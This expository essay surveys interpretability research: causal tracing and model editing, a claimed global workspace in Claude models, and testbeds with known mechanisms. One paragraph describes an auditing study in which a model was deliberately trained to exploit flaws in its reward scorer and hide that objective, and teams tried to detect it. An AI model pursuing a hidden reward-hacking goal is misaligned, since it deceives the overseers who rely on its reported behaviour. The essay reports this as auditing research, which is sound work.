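In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues located facts in GPT models with a method called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added noise to the activations for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers was especially effective at bringing the answer back. When they edited weights in that region, they could make the model place the tower in Rome, which seemed to support the idea that knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to change it.

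In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should succeed more often in layers where tracing finds a large effect for the fact being edited. In the model GPT-J, they found almost no such relationship. The tracing results explained at most about 3% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained, even when they redesigned the editing problem to resemble tracing more closely.

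The tracing results may still be correct, because where a model holds information doesn't determine where an editor can most easily override it. Suppose a model retrieves "Paris" in layer 6 and later layers pass it on. Restoring layer 6 brings the answer back, but an editor could either write "Rome" in layer 6 or overwrite "Paris" in layer 9.

Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues partly defended localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They distinguished components that look up a fact from components that merely have a large effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the team asked for the fact in other formats, and the model relearned the removed facts more slowly. On this evidence, location helps researchers edit a model if they also know what the components do and judge an edit by more than the prompt used to make it.

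Conversely, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part of a model normally carries out the behaviour, especially if someone searched hard for the edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that optimised edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

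### A workspace in a language model

Some identifications come with predictions from another science. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as many specialised processes working in parallel, most of them unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many other processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that part of Anthropic's Claude models works in much the same way. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

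They found this part by looking for content the model could output as words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" immediately or later in the text. They call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

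The J-space's connection with verbal report can't count as a prediction, because they defined it by that connection. The rest of the theory can be tested. These are four of its predictions:

| Prediction from the theory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many processes can use the same content | Replace "France" with "China" (and similar swaps) in prompts about the capital, language, continent and so on | The right answer for the new word in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
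| Routine processing doesn't need the workspace | Replace "Spanish" with "French" while the model works on a Spanish text | Asked for an author in that language, the model names Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it continues the text in Spanish |
| Capacity is small | Count the word directions active at one time | Typically about 25, which account for less than 10% of the variation in activations |
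| Content enters suddenly | Blend two country names in the input, in varying proportions | Early layers follow the blend gradually, but from about 38% of the way through the network they switch abruptly from one country to the other |

The Spanish text is the most convincing of these. A rival explanation of the J-space is that a system trained to produce words would keep its intermediate results in a form close to words. This would explain why swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model give 6 instead of 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It doesn't as obviously explain why "Spanish" is equally active in both tasks but affects only the question about authors.

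Removing the ten most active word directions at each position gave a similar result. Accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. On a set of mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps, as one would expect if written steps can partly replace the workspace.

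However, Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space can't fail. To test the prediction, researchers would have to decide which tasks are automatic before running the experiment, perhaps by using tasks people can do without attention.

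The sudden switch is weaker evidence, since many networks that must settle on one answer might show a similar one. But the team measured it without using the directions associated with words, and it began at about the layer where coherent words first appear in the J-space, so the two findings support each other. The team leaves open whether the switch resembles what happens in the brain, and doesn't claim to have found separate specialised processors or the loops through which a brain's workspace sends information back.

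It also matters whether someone predicted a result before seeing it. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the model of the brain that inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the report on that work was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly in response to their queries. They marked the passages in their commentary about findings that arrived after their first draft. A result that a theorist asks for and then gets is stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, even if the two look identical in the finished paper.

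The boldest prediction was about further training. If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it reasons when nobody asks. The team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, which they had not trained directly. Training on ethical text might have caused this without any workspace, but removing the implanted representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This links the improvement to the part of the network that is central to the theory. Geiger and colleagues wanted explanations to provide predictions about future learning, as this one did.

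### Networks with known mechanisms

Language models don't come with a description of their mechanisms to check a method's findings against, but researchers can build a mechanism themselves and test whether the method finds it. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and count how many of the real connections it finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

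Transformers made this way are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may work on them and fail elsewhere. In *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained networks to match a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions, while preventing parts of the network outside the algorithm from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. But because the training uses interchange interventions, the networks may suit methods that also use them.

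A known mechanism can also have more than one correct description. If the answer key listed H₁ and H₂ only as recording *whether* the first two numbers are equal, a strict marker would reject a method's better answer that they record *how far apart* the numbers are.

In other tests, researchers hide a disposition instead of a circuit. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The teams didn't know the answer, which makes this a harder test than finding suspicious words in a model when you already know how it was trained. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned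 the model, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone.

### Prediction without a mechanism, and a mechanism without predictions

Researchers can predict a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Llama's confidence predicted its mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. An exact copy of a model would predict every output without explaining any of them. Researchers can also control behaviour without finding a real mechanism, as they did with the maps that let a sentence's topic determine its sentiment.

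An accurate prediction supports an identification only to the extent that people couldn't have predicted as well without it. The comparison between probes in different places meets this requirement for prices and names, but not for multiple choice. For prices and names, someone who ignored the mechanism could have trained the probe at the last word and would have done worse. The swaps between months and ordinary sums in Llama also meet the requirement, since few people would expect a question about August to produce the number 14 unless they believed that the model adds before it converts to a month.

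A true identification can also predict very little. Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting mistakes, but that this relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. If a model always registers the price of an item but sometimes fails to compare it with the upper bound, knowing where it registers the price won't reveal which answers are wrong.

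That is not a reason to reject the identification, just as Hase's results don't refute causal tracing. The identification may show where the model keeps the price but be the wrong tool for predicting errors. In the pair-comparing network, H₁ and H₂ would compare the first pair whether w was 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, so knowing only that they do this isn't enough to work out whether the network's limit is 19, 199 or 1,999.
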